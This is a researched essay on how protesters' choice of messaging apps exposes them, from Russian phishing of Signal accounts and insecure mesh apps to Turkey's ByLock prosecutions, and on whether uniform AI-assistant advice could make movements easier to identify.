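Signal lets people read their messages on a laptop or tablet, which they link to their account by scanning a QR code with their phone. Black (2025), in *Signals of Trouble*, describes how hackers aligned with the Russian state abused this feature. They disguised QR codes as group invitations, security alerts or Signal's own instructions. Anyone who scanned one linked their account to the hackers' device, which then received every new message at the same time they did. One group imitated an app that the Ukrainian army uses to aim artillery. Another, the Russian military intelligence unit known as Sandworm, helped soldiers link accounts on phones captured in battle.

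The hackers could read the messages without breaking Signal's encryption because the user had unknowingly approved the hackers' device, and Signal encrypts messages for all of a user's devices.

By early 2026, similar attacks were reaching politicians and journalists across Europe. BfV and BSI's *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), a notice from Germany's domestic intelligence service and its cybersecurity agency, describes two methods. Some attackers posed as "Signal Support" or "Signal Security ChatBot", warned that the target was about to lose private data, and asked for a PIN or a code sent by text message. Others persuaded the target to scan a QR code.

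| | Account taken over with a PIN or code | Extra device linked with a QR code |
|---|---|---|
| New messages, including group chats | Exposed | Exposed |
| Older messages | Not exposed | Last 45 days exposed |
| Contact list | Exposed | Exposed |
| Attacker can write as the victim | Yes | Yes |
| Victim's access | Lost | Unchanged, so the victim rarely notices at once |

Following standard security advice would have limited some of this damage. If the five hospital organizers had set their messages to disappear after a week, a newly linked device would probably have shown at most a week of old messages instead of 45 days' worth.

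The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) attributes the campaign to Russian state hackers and confirms that Dutch government employees were among the victims. It says the hackers targeted individual accounts and exploited no technical flaw in either app. A warning from the American agencies FBI and CISA, *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), reports that the campaign got into thousands of accounts worldwide without breaking the apps or their encryption.

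In Germany the victims included the president of the Bundestag, Julia Klöckner, and, according to media reports, two government ministers. *Signal Phishing Attack* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that a former vice-president of the foreign intelligence service was also a victim. Amnesty International's Security Lab viewed the attackers' database and found more than 13,700 phone numbers of potential victims in January, according to *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026).

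Some of the attackers' tools were apparently ready-made. Bernhard (2026), in *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche*, traces part of the campaign to a program called Defisher, which someone was still advertising on Russian hacker forums in 2024. The FBI announced in June that it had seized 26 web addresses connected to the attacks, but the attackers adapted. That month, the FBI and CISA warned that the attackers were also trying to get the keys that unlock users' backups. A victim can create a new key, but the attackers keep any backup they have already downloaded.

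In October and November, people in France and Germany received Signal messages designed to steal their Telegram accounts. *Neue Phishing-Angriffe auf Journalisten und Politiker über Signal-Messenger* (Hock, 2026) describes one message that offered a video call about peace talks and another that offered a preview of a Telegram group. It is unclear whether either worked. For people who had both apps, using Telegram as a second messenger offered no protection because the attackers were targeting their Telegram accounts.

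None of these reports names a protest movement as a victim. The closest cases are members of French civil society and Pour l'Ukraine, a pro-Ukrainian organization that the attackers impersonated in messages. The Security Service of Ukraine warns that Russian intelligence also targets ordinary citizens' accounts. The German agencies point out that the methods take little technical skill, so other governments and ordinary criminals can use them too, though a local police force might find it simpler to seize the nurse's phone than to imitate Signal.

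Protesters who are used to getting security advice from an AI might also be quicker to trust something called "Signal Security ChatBot". Nobody seems to have tested this.

### From one account to the whole group

A stolen account puts everyone who writes to its owner at risk. According to Reuter, the attackers collected their victims' contacts and sent those people new messages. Guillaume Champeau, a French lawyer, received one that seemed to come from a good friend he often discussed politics with. Most people would be less suspicious of a message like that than of one from a stranger who claims to work for Signal.

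The risk therefore rises with the size of the group. If each member has a 2% chance of losing their account, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 11% in a committee of six, 40% in a group of 25, and practically 100% in a group of 2,000. Once one member has been fooled, the risk to the others is probably higher, because the next messages come from a friend's account. Restricting the group of 25's secrets to a committee of six would help on any messenger, while moving the whole group to another messenger would help only if that messenger's users were harder to fool.

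Some of the movements' own habits also help these attackers. When the nurse puts a QR code for a Signal group on the wall at a public meeting, she teaches newcomers to scan a code, which is what a forger would ask them to do. The German notice advises people to scan QR codes with Signal only when linking their own device, and to ignore group invitations they didn't ask for. A movement that recruits through QR codes can't easily follow this advice. Someone could instead stand next to the code and tell people to stop if their phone offers to link a device instead of joining a group.

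The Dutch notice explains how a group can look for stolen accounts. A member who appears twice in the list may have lost one account and opened another. An intruder may also have renamed the stolen account "Deleted account" to avoid notice. The group should check with the person by phone or email, not on Signal or WhatsApp, and if the administrator's account may be stolen, everyone should leave and start a new group. A fallback is therefore useful even when nothing is blocked, because members need another way to confirm each other's identity.

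### Fake copies of messengers

Some attackers offer a fake version of the whole app. In October 2025 the security company ESET (2025) reported two families of Android spyware, ProSpy and ToSpy. ProSpy posed as the messengers Signal and ToTok, while ToSpy posed only as ToTok. Both copied files, photos, contacts and chat backups from the phone, and ESET confirmed cases in the United Arab Emirates.

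Neither was in the official app stores. According to Help Net Security's *ProSpy and ToSpy*, people had to install them by hand from websites that posed as legitimate services, including one that imitated Samsung's app store. This protects people who can use the official stores, but a government can remove that protection by having an app taken down. People then look for copies elsewhere, and a well-known name makes a fake copy easy to pass off. In Sudan, some activists had shops install their apps, and at least one confused Signal with an unrelated messenger, so passing off a fake there would have been fairly easy.

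Choosing a less common messenger would not have been safer here. CyberScoop's *Android spyware disguised as legitimate messaging apps targets UAE victims, researchers reveal* recounts that The New York Times had described ToTok as a way for the Emirati government to spy on its users, and that the app had been practically defunct since 2020. If the Times report was right, even people who installed the real ToTok were exposed to surveillance. The spyware's makers still used the name, presenting their spyware as an improved version called "ToTok Pro".

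An AI assistant could reduce this risk by sending people to the official store, or increase it by inventing a download address, as some models did with bank login pages.

### Bridgefy and other offline messengers

Protesters who expect an internet shutdown need a mesh app that works over Bluetooth. Few such apps exist, and none has a security record like Signal's. After protesters in Hong Kong tried Bridgefy in 2019, Albrecht and colleagues analyzed the app's security in *Breaking Bridgefy*.

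Unlike the attacks on Signal accounts, most of the attacks they demonstrated didn't require anyone to be fooled. *(In)Security of Mobile Apps in Developing Countries* (2024) summarizes what they found:

- An attacker could track users and work out who was in contact with whom.
- Bridgefy had no effective way to check who had sent a message, so an attacker could impersonate other users or get between two people who were talking.
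- Some attacks could break the encryption and reveal what a message said.
- A single malicious file could disable the whole network.

Any of these could have been disastrous for a protest during a blackout. An attacker could have impersonated an organizer and sent marchers to the wrong street, or shut down the network when people had no other way to communicate.

Bridgefy responded by adopting Signal's encryption protocol. *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* (2022) reports that this left many of the metadata problems unsolved, and Eikenberg and colleagues found further flaws in how the app was built. An app's use of Signal's encryption is therefore weaker evidence of its security than it might seem.

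According to *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025), Bridgefy's website still advertised the app for protests in late 2025, although the app had also failed under heavy traffic at protests. Bridgefy also offers its technology to other developers, so someone who switches to another app could still depend on the same code.

The alternatives have had less scrutiny or a shorter history. FireChat offered end-to-end encrypted chats, but *FoSAM* (2026) says it is unclear what security they provided. BitChat came out in July 2025, and protesters in Nepal were using it before the end of the year. *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (2026) reports that critics found its security inadequate at release and that its developers then updated it.

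Until a mesh app has a better security record, a committee should probably use one only for messages the police may read. Leaking "The march starts at noon" would do little harm, though the phone may still reveal that its owner was at the march. The committee should not use the app to send a list of people who need a lift home.

### What popularity buys

People who defend shared tools can fairly reply that Bridgefy is what a movement risks when it leaves the popular ones. More people examine a popular app, its makers have more reason to fix it, and more trainers know how to use it safely. Experience with these apps mostly supports this:

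| App | What investigators or critics reported | Who was exposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Attackers tricked users into linking devices or giving up codes | People who were tricked, and their group chats | Signal added warnings and confirmations, and attackers tried new tricks |
| Bridgefy | Flaws in the app itself | Potentially every user | Bridgefy changed its encryption, but other problems remained |
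| BitChat | Inadequate security at release | Potentially its early users | The developers updated it |
| ToTok | The app was itself a government spying tool | Potentially every user | The app was practically discontinued |

The comparison is a little unfair to Bridgefy and BitChat, because sending messages without the internet is harder than what Signal does. The evidence about Signal also comes from investigations of phishing, not audits of its code. Still, Russian intelligence had strong reasons to read these people's messages and spent months tricking them one at a time. This suggests that breaking Signal's encryption was harder, though a government that had broken it would be unlikely to say so.

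Bridgefy's popularity also led to its audit, but only after protesters had started to rely on it. An obscure messenger may have just as many flaws and no one looking for them. Its users might take the lack of reported flaws as evidence that it is secure.

Large campaigns are also easier to discover. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, received one of the fake Signal messages, and his was entry number 13,730 in the attackers' database. An attacker who writes to thousands of people will eventually reach someone who investigates phishing professionally. If the police sent a similar message to 40 users of a little-known app, they might never reach an investigator.

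The claim about quick repairs is weaker, because phishing exploits users' judgment, which a software update can't fix. Google reported in February 2025 that Signal had already strengthened the app against this kind of phishing, but a year later the German agencies were still describing the QR-code method. In January 2026 the news site netzpolitik.org revealed that the attackers were targeting journalists. Signal's new protections came in May, more than three months later. According to Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* (2026), the app now tells users that profile names are unverified and asks for a second confirmation before they accept a message request. In July BfV's *Sicherheits- und Verteidigungsbranche als Zielfläche* (2026) warned the defense industry about the same campaign.

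Users of a popular messenger benefit from shared training. Agencies in several countries published instructions for spotting the attacks, and the German notice lists the exact menus in Signal where users can turn on a registration lock and look for unknown devices. Nobody is likely to publish such a guide for a messenger with a few thousand users. An assistant can pass these instructions on to everyone who asks. Giving everyone the same advice is an advantage here, since the police gain almost nothing from knowing that protesters check their linked devices.

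German politicians soon argued about whether to leave Signal. Andrea Lindholz, a vice-president of the Bundestag, wanted the parliament to offer a switch to the European messenger Wire, according to the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed. Ó Cearbhaill opposed banning Signal for federal officials. He considers its security excellent and thinks the risk of such attacks is no lower on other services, as the news agency dts reports in *Experte sieht russische Hacker hinter Phishing-Angriff auf Politiker*.

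He is probably right about the Bundestag, because attackers who want to read its members' messages would follow them to Wire. The Dutch intelligence services think Russia targeted Signal because its good reputation attracts people with secrets. WhatsApp has far more users, but attackers care more about where the interesting people are. A committee of six that moved to Wire on its own might well receive fewer fake support messages, since mass campaigns would miss it. The move would do little to protect it from a police officer who already knew its members' names.

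### Which weaknesses a new app removes

Switching messengers solves some problems. Hong Kong's protesters could hide their phone numbers on Telegram, but hiding a number protects less than it seems to if an app also lets people find their friends by number. An officer who already has a suspect's number could save it as a contact and perhaps learn which account it belongs to. Switching to an app that lets users turn off lookup by number, or that doesn't need a phone number, removes the problem.

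But other weaknesses would follow the five organizers to any messenger they chose:

| Weakness | Would a different messenger help? |
|---|---|
| Flawed encryption | Yes, if the new app is better built |
| Phone numbers that identify members | Yes, if the new app hides them properly |
| Fake support messages | Only until attackers imitate the new app |
| Secretly linked devices | Only if the new app can't link devices or makes it harder |
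| An unlocked phone in police hands | No |
| An informer in the group | No |
| Spyware on the phone | No |

Spyware is the clearest case because it reads messages on the phone, where the app has already decrypted them. Black describes Infamous Chisel, Android spyware that the British and Ukrainian authorities attribute to Sandworm. It searched phones for message files from several messaging apps, including Signal. If the nurse uses Signal for one committee and WhatsApp for another on the same phone, spyware like this could collect both sets of messages. Keeping the committees apart would require a separate phone for each or, better still, a different person.

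## When a common app hides its users and when it identifies them

Even if the police can't read someone's messages, they can identify that person as a likely protester from the messaging app on their phone, mainly when few people outside the movement use it. In Turkey, where one messenger spread mainly within a single religious movement, courts treated its use as proof of membership in a terrorist organization.

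### Safety in other people's numbers

A user's anonymity set is the group of people from whom an observer can't distinguish her. In *Anonymity Loves Company* (2006), Dingledine and Mathewson argue that the size of this group should influence which privacy tool people choose. They start with two imaginary programs for encrypting email. HeavyCrypto is more secure if people use it correctly, and LightCrypto is easier to use. Someone who picks HeavyCrypto may end up less secure, because her friends are more likely to misuse it or give up and send unencrypted messages.

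Anonymity depends on other people more than encryption does. Two friends who use encryption properly can protect a message without anyone's help, but they can't be anonymous if they are the network's only users. An organization that wants to hide its members has to let outsiders use its network too, because an observer would know that every connection on a private network came from that organization. Each outsider who joins makes the existing users safer, even if they never communicate with each other.

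An easy tool with many users can therefore be safer than a stronger one with few. Mixminion, an anonymous email network, delayed messages so that even someone watching the whole network would have trouble matching senders to recipients. Tor is fast enough for web browsing, but someone who watches both ends of a connection can match them by their timing. If Mixminion had 100 users and Tor had 100,000, an observer too weak to trace messages on either would have 1,000 times as many suspects on Tor. Mixminion would be the better choice only against a much stronger observer. Dingledine and Mathewson, who helped design both networks, admit that developers can't say which is safer, because they can't predict how many users each will attract or what attackers will be able to do.

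The number of users can also overstate the protection. If an attacker is 98% sure that Alice sent a message and gives Bob and Carol a 1% chance each, the anonymity set still has three members. Entropy, a measure of unpredictability also used for passwords, takes these odds into account. It is only 0.16 bits here, compared with 1.58 bits if all three were equally likely to be the sender.

Users also have to behave alike. One early anonymous email network let people choose their own encryption method and message size, so anyone with unusual preferences stood out. Standardized advice can help if an assistant tells everyone to keep a tool's default settings, because protesters will then look like the tool's other users. But if it tells only protesters to change a setting that outsiders can see, the change will make them recognizable as a group.

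Who the other users are also matters. In one of Dingledine and Mathewson's examples, a lone user of a network has no anonymity. If a thousand Communists join, she becomes anonymous, but everyone assumes she is a Communist. She becomes hard to profile only when a thousand random citizens join.

### How ByLock became evidence

ByLock was an encrypted messenger that appeared in Google's app store in early 2014. Anyone could download it, but it spread mainly among followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States. In July 2016, part of the Turkish army attempted a coup in which more than 250 people died. The government blamed Gülen's followers, who deny involvement, and began arresting them in large numbers.

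The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) describes how the Turkish authorities used ByLock. A few months before the coup attempt, Turkey's intelligence agency, MİT, accessed the app's main server in Lithuania. It found 215,092 registrations and recovered about 20 million messages and emails. From these it concluded that ByLock was an app for Gülen's movement disguised as an ordinary messenger. MİT said that almost all of the decrypted content concerned the movement's activities, but its own figures were 15 million of 17 million messages and 2 million of 3 million emails.

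MİT also treated ordinary security features as signs of a secret network. ByLock asked for no personal information and deleted messages automatically, and its users chose long passwords. In another case, two forensic experts replied that many messengers had similar features and that Snapchat and Telegram could also delete messages automatically. A protester who followed a standard security guide would also have a long password and disappearing messages.

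Because ByLock didn't ask for names, the authorities identified people from their internet connections:

1. MİT used the server's logs to find the nine internet addresses that ByLock used.
2. The authorities searched Turkish internet providers' records for connections to those nine addresses.
3. They matched each connection to the mobile or broadband subscriber who paid for it.

This didn't require anyone to read a message, but it identified the subscriber, who wasn't necessarily the person holding the phone.

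VPNs gave users only partial protection. In November 2014 ByLock's administrator blocked some Turkish addresses, so people at those addresses needed a VPN to connect. MİT believed the block was really meant to hide users. But internet providers' records still covered the months before the change and any moment when a user's VPN dropped out.

By March 2017 MİT had a list of 129,862 ByLock users. In December the authorities took 11,480 people off the list, equivalent to about 9% of the March total, because a trap called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain"), built into other apps, had connected their phones to ByLock's server without their knowledge.

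Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reported in 2024 that Turkey had purged or arrested more than 90,000 people for allegedly using ByLock. The total number of convictions is less clear. The justice ministry counts more than 127,000 people convicted of links to the movement since 2016, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court faults Turkey for unfair trials of 591 people convicted*, but that figure includes cases that didn't involve the app.

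### The case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, was on the list. Police arrested him in September 2016, and he told them he had never heard of ByLock. Computer Weekly reports that official records showed 380 connections from his phone to the app's server on six days in October 2015. A court sentenced him to more than six years in prison. The court also cited his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a teachers' union and an association, but the government later agreed that these would not have been enough without ByLock.

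The offense was membership in an armed terrorist organization, and Turkish law required prosecutors to prove knowledge and intent. Turkey's highest appeal court had made this much easier by holding that the dates, addresses and number of someone's connections were enough to show that they belonged to the network. What they wrote and to whom mattered mainly for working out their rank.

The European Court ruled in September 2023 that Turkey had violated Yalçınkaya's rights in three ways:

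- **Punishment without law.** The Turkish courts had treated use of the app as proof of the whole offense, creating an "almost automatic presumption of guilt". They never showed that Yalçınkaya knew of any violent aims or intended to further them.
- **Unfair trial.** The courts withheld the raw ByLock data without explaining why, and didn't properly address his doubts about its reliability.
- **Freedom of association.** The courts used his membership of a union and an association against him, although both were legal at the time.

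The European Court accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary commercial messenger and that using it could suggest some connection with the movement. But the Turkish courts had themselves described a movement with seven layers, and accepted that people in the lowest two might not know of any terrorist aims. Because many of them used the app, its use couldn't show which users knew of those aims.

Yalçınkaya's alleged connections came more than a year before any Turkish court ruled that the movement was a terrorist organization. The European Court didn't think this alone made the conviction unlawful, because Turkish law allows courts to punish earlier membership if the person acted knowingly. Protesters therefore can't assume that an app won't be used as evidence against them just because nobody objects to it when they install it.

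More than 8,000 similar complaints were already pending before the European Court of Human Rights, which told Turkey to fix the general problem. Turkish courts have done so only in part. The Arrested Lawyers Initiative, an advocacy group, reports that the court in Kayseri convicted Yalçınkaya again.

Turkey's Constitutional Court has ruled both for and against ByLock users. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s Constitutional Court faults Gülen-linked conviction based mainly on ByLock app use* describes its ruling for Ramazan Çakır, another teacher. The court found that the judges who convicted him had not explained how using ByLock proved intent or a role in the organization. But in July 2026, according to Samanyolu Haber's *AYM, AİHM kararını yok saydı* (2026), it rejected a complaint from a user known as D.B., who had been sentenced to almost seven years. Samanyolu Haber, which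 sympathizes with the movement, calls this a direct contradiction of Strasbourg. The two Turkish rulings are formally compatible, because Çakır won on the right to a reasoned decision, whereas D.B. complained of punishment without law. In practice, courts can apparently still imprison ByLock users if they give better reasons for the conviction.

The European Court of Human Rights has continued to find violations, including unfair trials for another 591 people in a single 2026 judgment. It awarded them no compensation and said reopening their cases would normally be the best remedy. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Prison sentence over alleged Gülen links suspended after top court orders retrial* reports that one defendant in Istanbul, whose conviction also rested on witness testimony, has a retrial hearing in January 2027, almost six years after he was convicted.

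### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Turkish police reported that 5,922 (68%) of the 8,723 people accused of belonging to the movement's secret structure in law enforcement had used ByLock. This figure doesn't show how many ByLock users were members, so it can't establish that someone with the app was likely to be one. Some of the 8,723 may also have become suspects because they had used the app.

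A simple example shows how far apart the two shares can be. A country has 20 million adults, of whom 62,500 belong to a protest movement, and 50,000 of these protesters use the same messenger:

| | Mass-market messenger | Specialist messenger |
|---|---|---|
| All users in the country | 10 million | 60,000 |
| Protesters among them | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of the movement that uses it | 80% | 80% |
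| Share of its users who are in the movement | 0.5% | 83% |
| Users who are not in the movement | 9.95 million | 10,000 |

The concentration index is the same for these two movements, because it depends only on how the members are spread across tools. But protesters who use the specialist app are much easier for the police to identify. A random user of the mass-market app has a 0.5% chance of being a protester (50,000 divided by 10 million), compared with 0.3% for any adult. For the specialist app, the chance is 83% (50,000 divided by 60,000). If the police arrest everyone who has the specialist app, they will catch most of the movement, along with 10,000 people who aren't part of it.

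Police rarely choose people at random, so the popular app protects its users less than these figures suggest. Suppose police stop 1,000 people near a march, half of them protesters. About 400 of the protesters and 250 of the bystanders will have the popular app, so finding it on a phone raises the chance that the owner is a protester from 50% to 62%. Hardly any bystanders will have the specialist app, so finding that one makes it almost certain that the owner is a protester.

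A specialist app can still hide which protester did something. If the police know only that the author of a leaflet uses the app, the author is hard to pick out among 50,000 protesters who also use it. But if the police want to know whether the nurse belongs to the movement, using the app makes her look guilty, because so many of its users are protesters.

Even a share of 83% doesn't show what any one user did. This was much of the European Court's objection to the ByLock convictions. Evidence that nearly all users belonged to the movement wouldn't show that a particular teacher knew of a plan for violence. But the police can detain people on much weaker grounds than a court should need to convict them, and Yalçınkaya was still in prison more than three years after his arrest.

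### Belarus: a channel inside a popular app

Using a popular app gives protesters little protection if the police look at what they do inside it. In Belarus, the opposition news outlet NEXTA ran three channels on Telegram. The largest had nearly 1 million subscribers in a country of 9.5 million, according to Euronews (2021). In late October 2021, the interior ministry declared the people behind the channels an extremist organization, so subscribers could face up to seven years in prison.

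The police were already detaining people for subscribing to banned channels. A few days before the ministry's decision, they detained about 30 people in Homel, RFE/RL reported, citing the human rights group Viasna. The Kyiv Post's *Human rights activists report numerous detentions in Belarus’ Gomel* adds that the charges fell under an administrative law on distributing or storing extremist material, so these people weren't facing the seven-year sentences. The practice has continued, and in a later case in Homel, Nasha Niva reported that a man's son was in detention awaiting trial for subscribing to a group with about a thousand members.

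Using Telegram revealed little about anyone in Belarus, but subscribing to a banned channel was itself the offense. The police didn't need to infer that a subscriber belonged to the opposition, so the charge didn't depend on how many subscribers were outside it. The large number of subscribers probably made any one of them unlikely to be among the 30 detained that day, but it didn't protect someone whose phone the police had already opened.

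For the hospital movement, the choice of app solves only part of the problem. The bus driver might use the country's most popular messenger and still have a group called "Save the Hospital" at the top of his screen.

### France: ordinary tools as signs of secrecy

The French "8 December" case shows that using several ordinary tools together can also look suspicious. Police arrested nine people on December 8, 2020, and prosecutors charged seven of them in connection with terrorism, according to *8 December 2020 case*, an encyclopedia article. The domestic intelligence service, DGSI, had written that the group's members "adopted a clandestine behaviour", citing their use of encrypted apps, public wifi, Tor, and Tails, an operating system designed to leave no traces on a computer. The investigating judge also noted that they communicated with each other only through encrypted apps, especially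 Signal.

These quotations come from *Criminalization of encryption* by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group that campaigned on the case. The group quoted the passages it objects to, so its account can't show how much the encryption mattered alongside the other evidence, but it does show that investigators treated widely recommended tools as suspicious. The group's *Encryption protects our rights, privacy is not a crime* says that prosecutors also cited VPNs, the email service Protonmail and even digital-security training, although France's cybersecurity and data protection agencies had recommended encryption.

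The DGSI also claimed that proof of a terrorist plan was missing because it was in encrypted messages nobody could read, according to EDRi's *“8 December” case*. Defense lawyers replied that "the absence of evidence becomes evidence itself". The defendants gave more ordinary explanations. La Quadrature du Net's *Encryption discussion during the 8 December trial* recounts that one defendant said she had wanted to keep what privacy she had left after giving her DNA in custody. A member of La Quadrature who had developed an encrypted messaging app testified that the tools were commonplace.

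He was right about each tool separately, but few people use all of them. Suppose 10% of adults have Signal, 2% use encrypted email and 1% use Tor. If these choices were independent, only 1 adult in 50,000 would use all three. The real share would be much higher, because people who care about privacy tend to use several such tools, but still far below 1%.

An assistant that gives every protester the same checklist could create a recognizable combination of common apps and settings. An officer who unlocked the phones of all five hospital organizers might find the same VPN, one-week message timer and privacy settings on each. Plenty of people have one of these, but if hardly anyone outside the movement has them all, the combination identifies its users the way a specialist app does.

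### When an assistant recommends a niche tool

When protesters all use the same specialist app, having the app identifies them, a danger they mostly avoid with a mass-market app.

AI advice could lead a movement to a specialist app without anyone intending it. An assistant that usually recommends Signal might suggest a lesser-known app if a protester says that Signal is blocked, or asks for an app that works without the internet or doesn't need a phone number. These requests are sensible, and a little-known app may be the best answer for the first person who asks. If the app has 10,000 ordinary users in the country and 1,000 protesters install it, only 9% of its users are protesters. With 10,000 protesters the share is 50%, and with 50,000 it is 83%. As more protesters install the app, even the first ones become easier to identify as protesters. To bring the share down to 10%, the app would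 need another 440,000 users from outside the movement.

A planned fallback can also help identify users. According to Turkey's highest appeal court, some ByLock messages contained instructions for members to switch to Eagle, Dingdong or Tango if the authorities discovered ByLock. Once the police had decrypted those messages, they knew which other apps to look for.

Turkish police said the movement urged its members to install ByLock from USB sticks or over Bluetooth, and the courts treated joining on the organization's instructions as part of the evidence. An AI assistant, by contrast, may recommend the same messenger to protesters as to a journalist, a divorced parent and a patient with an embarrassing illness, whose use of it would make the protesters harder to identify. A protester could also explain that she installed the app because ChatGPT suggested it, but if the police found that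 conversation, they might also find her plans for the march.

Protesters lose the cover of an app's other users if the assistant recommends the app only to people who mention a protest. The assistant might carefully adapt its advice to each user's threat model and still give protesters an app that nobody else has a reason to install.

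## Ways to vary the advice, and their costs

The police can predict an assistant's advice if it tells every protester the same thing, but if it advises protesters differently from everyone else, the police may recognize them by the advice they follow. More varied answers would not necessarily help, because the members of a committee can't message each other if each has installed a different app. Ideally, everyone in a group would use the same tools, and different groups would use different ones.

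### Agreement within groups, variety between them

Take a movement of 1,000 people in 40 groups of 25, with four equally good messengers to choose from:

| | Members of one group share a messenger | Members of different groups share one | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same one | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Each person picks one at random | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Each group picks one at random | 100% | 25% | 0.27 |

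The last two arrangements have nearly the same concentration index, although only the last lets the members of every committee talk among themselves. The index hardly changes because two randomly chosen members rarely belong to the same committee. Anyone who tests a remedy should therefore measure agreement within and between committees separately.

The right pattern also depends on the kind of advice:

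| Advice | Who should do the same thing |
|---|---|
| Long passcodes, updates, checks for linked devices | Everyone |
| Main messenger and fallback | Everyone in a group, though groups can differ |
| VPN | Nobody has to |
| Code words and meeting places | Everyone in a group, but no two groups |

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether AI models can match or differ on purpose. They asked 16 models and 301 Americans to name things such as a city, a color or a disease. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner, or to differ from one. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

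| | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models clearly adjusted to the task, but they were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. In their written reasoning, they often identified the right strategy for differing, which was to avoid the obvious answer and pick an obscure one, but two copies presumably tend to think of the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy of itself made little difference on average. Results also varied widely between models. When trying to differ, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself 11% of the time and Google's Gemma 3 93%.

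An assistant that advises a movement has a harder task than any of these models had. It would need to keep its answers consistent within each group and vary them between groups, without knowing who belongs to which group. When the nurse and the bus driver open separate chats, the assistant can't tell that they sit on the same committee.

The company could find out which accounts belong to the same committee, for example by letting the committee choose a shared phrase and giving everyone who types it the same recommendation. But it would then have a record linking those accounts, and the police would probably want that record more than the name of the committee's messenger.

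### Tailored advice

The least controversial change would be to fit the advice to the user's country and threat model. Assistants don't do this reliably yet. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested four chatbots on questions about partners who use technology to spy on, harass or control someone. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are general models, while Ruth and Aimee were made for victims of abuse.

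Experts rated 268 chatbot responses and found that 86% fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety (the paper's introduction gives 81%). In 21 cases a chatbot recommended a VPN against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment, none of which a VPN stops. Eighty responses left out a warning that changing something could provoke the abuser. The chatbots also told people to secure their wifi when the abuser lived in the same home and could easily know the password.

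Much of this advice would have been sensible for someone else. The researchers had told the general models to put the victim's safety first, and the specialist chatbots did no better. A standing instruction to consider the user's situation is therefore apparently not enough. Newer models may do better, and a real user could ask follow-up questions, which the test didn't allow.

In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, an earlier study from the same group, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2025) found related problems when they asked GPT, Llama and Gemini 900 everyday security questions. The models had good general knowledge, but some of their advice was out of date, and they oversold products, for example by recommending VPNs as protection against phishing. The researchers tentatively suggest that marketing material had influenced the models, in which case the models need better sources before their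 advice can be better tailored.

NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, the team's summary, proposes judging advice by asking a single question, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" For a movement, it also matters what happens if everyone follows it, and tailoring does little to vary the advice within a movement. The five hospital organizers live in the same city and face much the same risks from the police. An assistant that tailored its advice perfectly would still recommend the same tools to them and to most other committees in the city. Tailoring mainly varies advice between countries, while a government is usually dealing with a movement in its own country.

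Even so, people with the same identity or cause can need different advice. *Like Lesbians Walking the Perimeter* describes how queer Americans reacted to the suggestion that they go on dates with an app that would call the police and send their location. A biracial man said he would never use it, because the police had racially profiled him in a gay neighborhood. An autistic participant objected because of police violence against queer and autistic people. Another participant, a writer, made his Facebook account private for safety and later reopened it because his friends couldn't share his work.

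The paper concludes that advice should explain why and how to do something, even if different sources then recommend different things. One participant who was shown the advice to use a private account couldn't judge it without knowing the reason.

Other researchers, such as the Carnegie Mellon group that tested repeated answers, worry more that inconsistent advice confuses people. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which contradictory and ambiguous advice led users to disagree about its value. Fourteen interviews are too few to settle this, and *Like Lesbians Walking the Perimeter* leaves open whether conflicting advice makes people trust its source less.

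Giving reasons with the advice may resolve much of the conflict between different answers. If the nurse hears only "use Signal" and the driver only "use WhatsApp", they will probably think one of the assistants is wrong. If the driver's answer adds that his colleagues are already on WhatsApp and that having Signal on his phone would stand out at a checkpoint, they can see why the answers differ and decide which reason matters more for their committee.

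### Properties instead of brands

An assistant could describe what to look for instead of naming an app. For example, it could suggest a messenger that encrypts group chats end to end by default, hides phone numbers and already has many users in the country. This description would still be useful if the government blocked the most obvious choice, and organizers could combine it with local knowledge that the assistant lacks.

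Describing requirements instead of naming an app would probably produce less variety than expected. If there are a dozen messengers and each of these three requirements rules out half of those that remain, only one or two are left. The nurse will also then ask which app fits the description, and the answer will often be Signal.

Many people can't check a tool's security properties themselves. One Hong Kong protester mistakenly believed that Telegram's group chats could be end-to-end encrypted, and ordinary customers can't see whether a VPN company keeps logs. Someone told only which features to look for could be fooled by any tool that advertises them, so a trustworthy source's recommendation of a specific tool may be safer.

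Recommending properties instead of products is most useful when different brands work in similar ways. Advice to install two VPNs that use different protocols is better than naming two popular VPNs, because a filter that recognizes one protocol can block many brands. For messengers, the most useful property may be that everyone in the group already has the app. Groups with different habits would then use different messengers, and nobody would have to persuade 25 people to install a new app.

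### A main tool and a fallback

An assistant could also recommend a main messenger and a fallback. A fallback works best when the whole movement shares it, but only until the police ask the assistant the same question and block both apps. The assistant should therefore offer several fallbacks and tell each group to choose one together.

An assistant will probably offer a wider range of options if it lists them in a single reply. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that when models answered the same question four times separately, only 15% of the sets of four contained an answer that leaned toward traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, 60% of the sets contained one. Sets written this way by one model also worked much better than separate answers from 21 models for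 teaching a model people's differing preferences.

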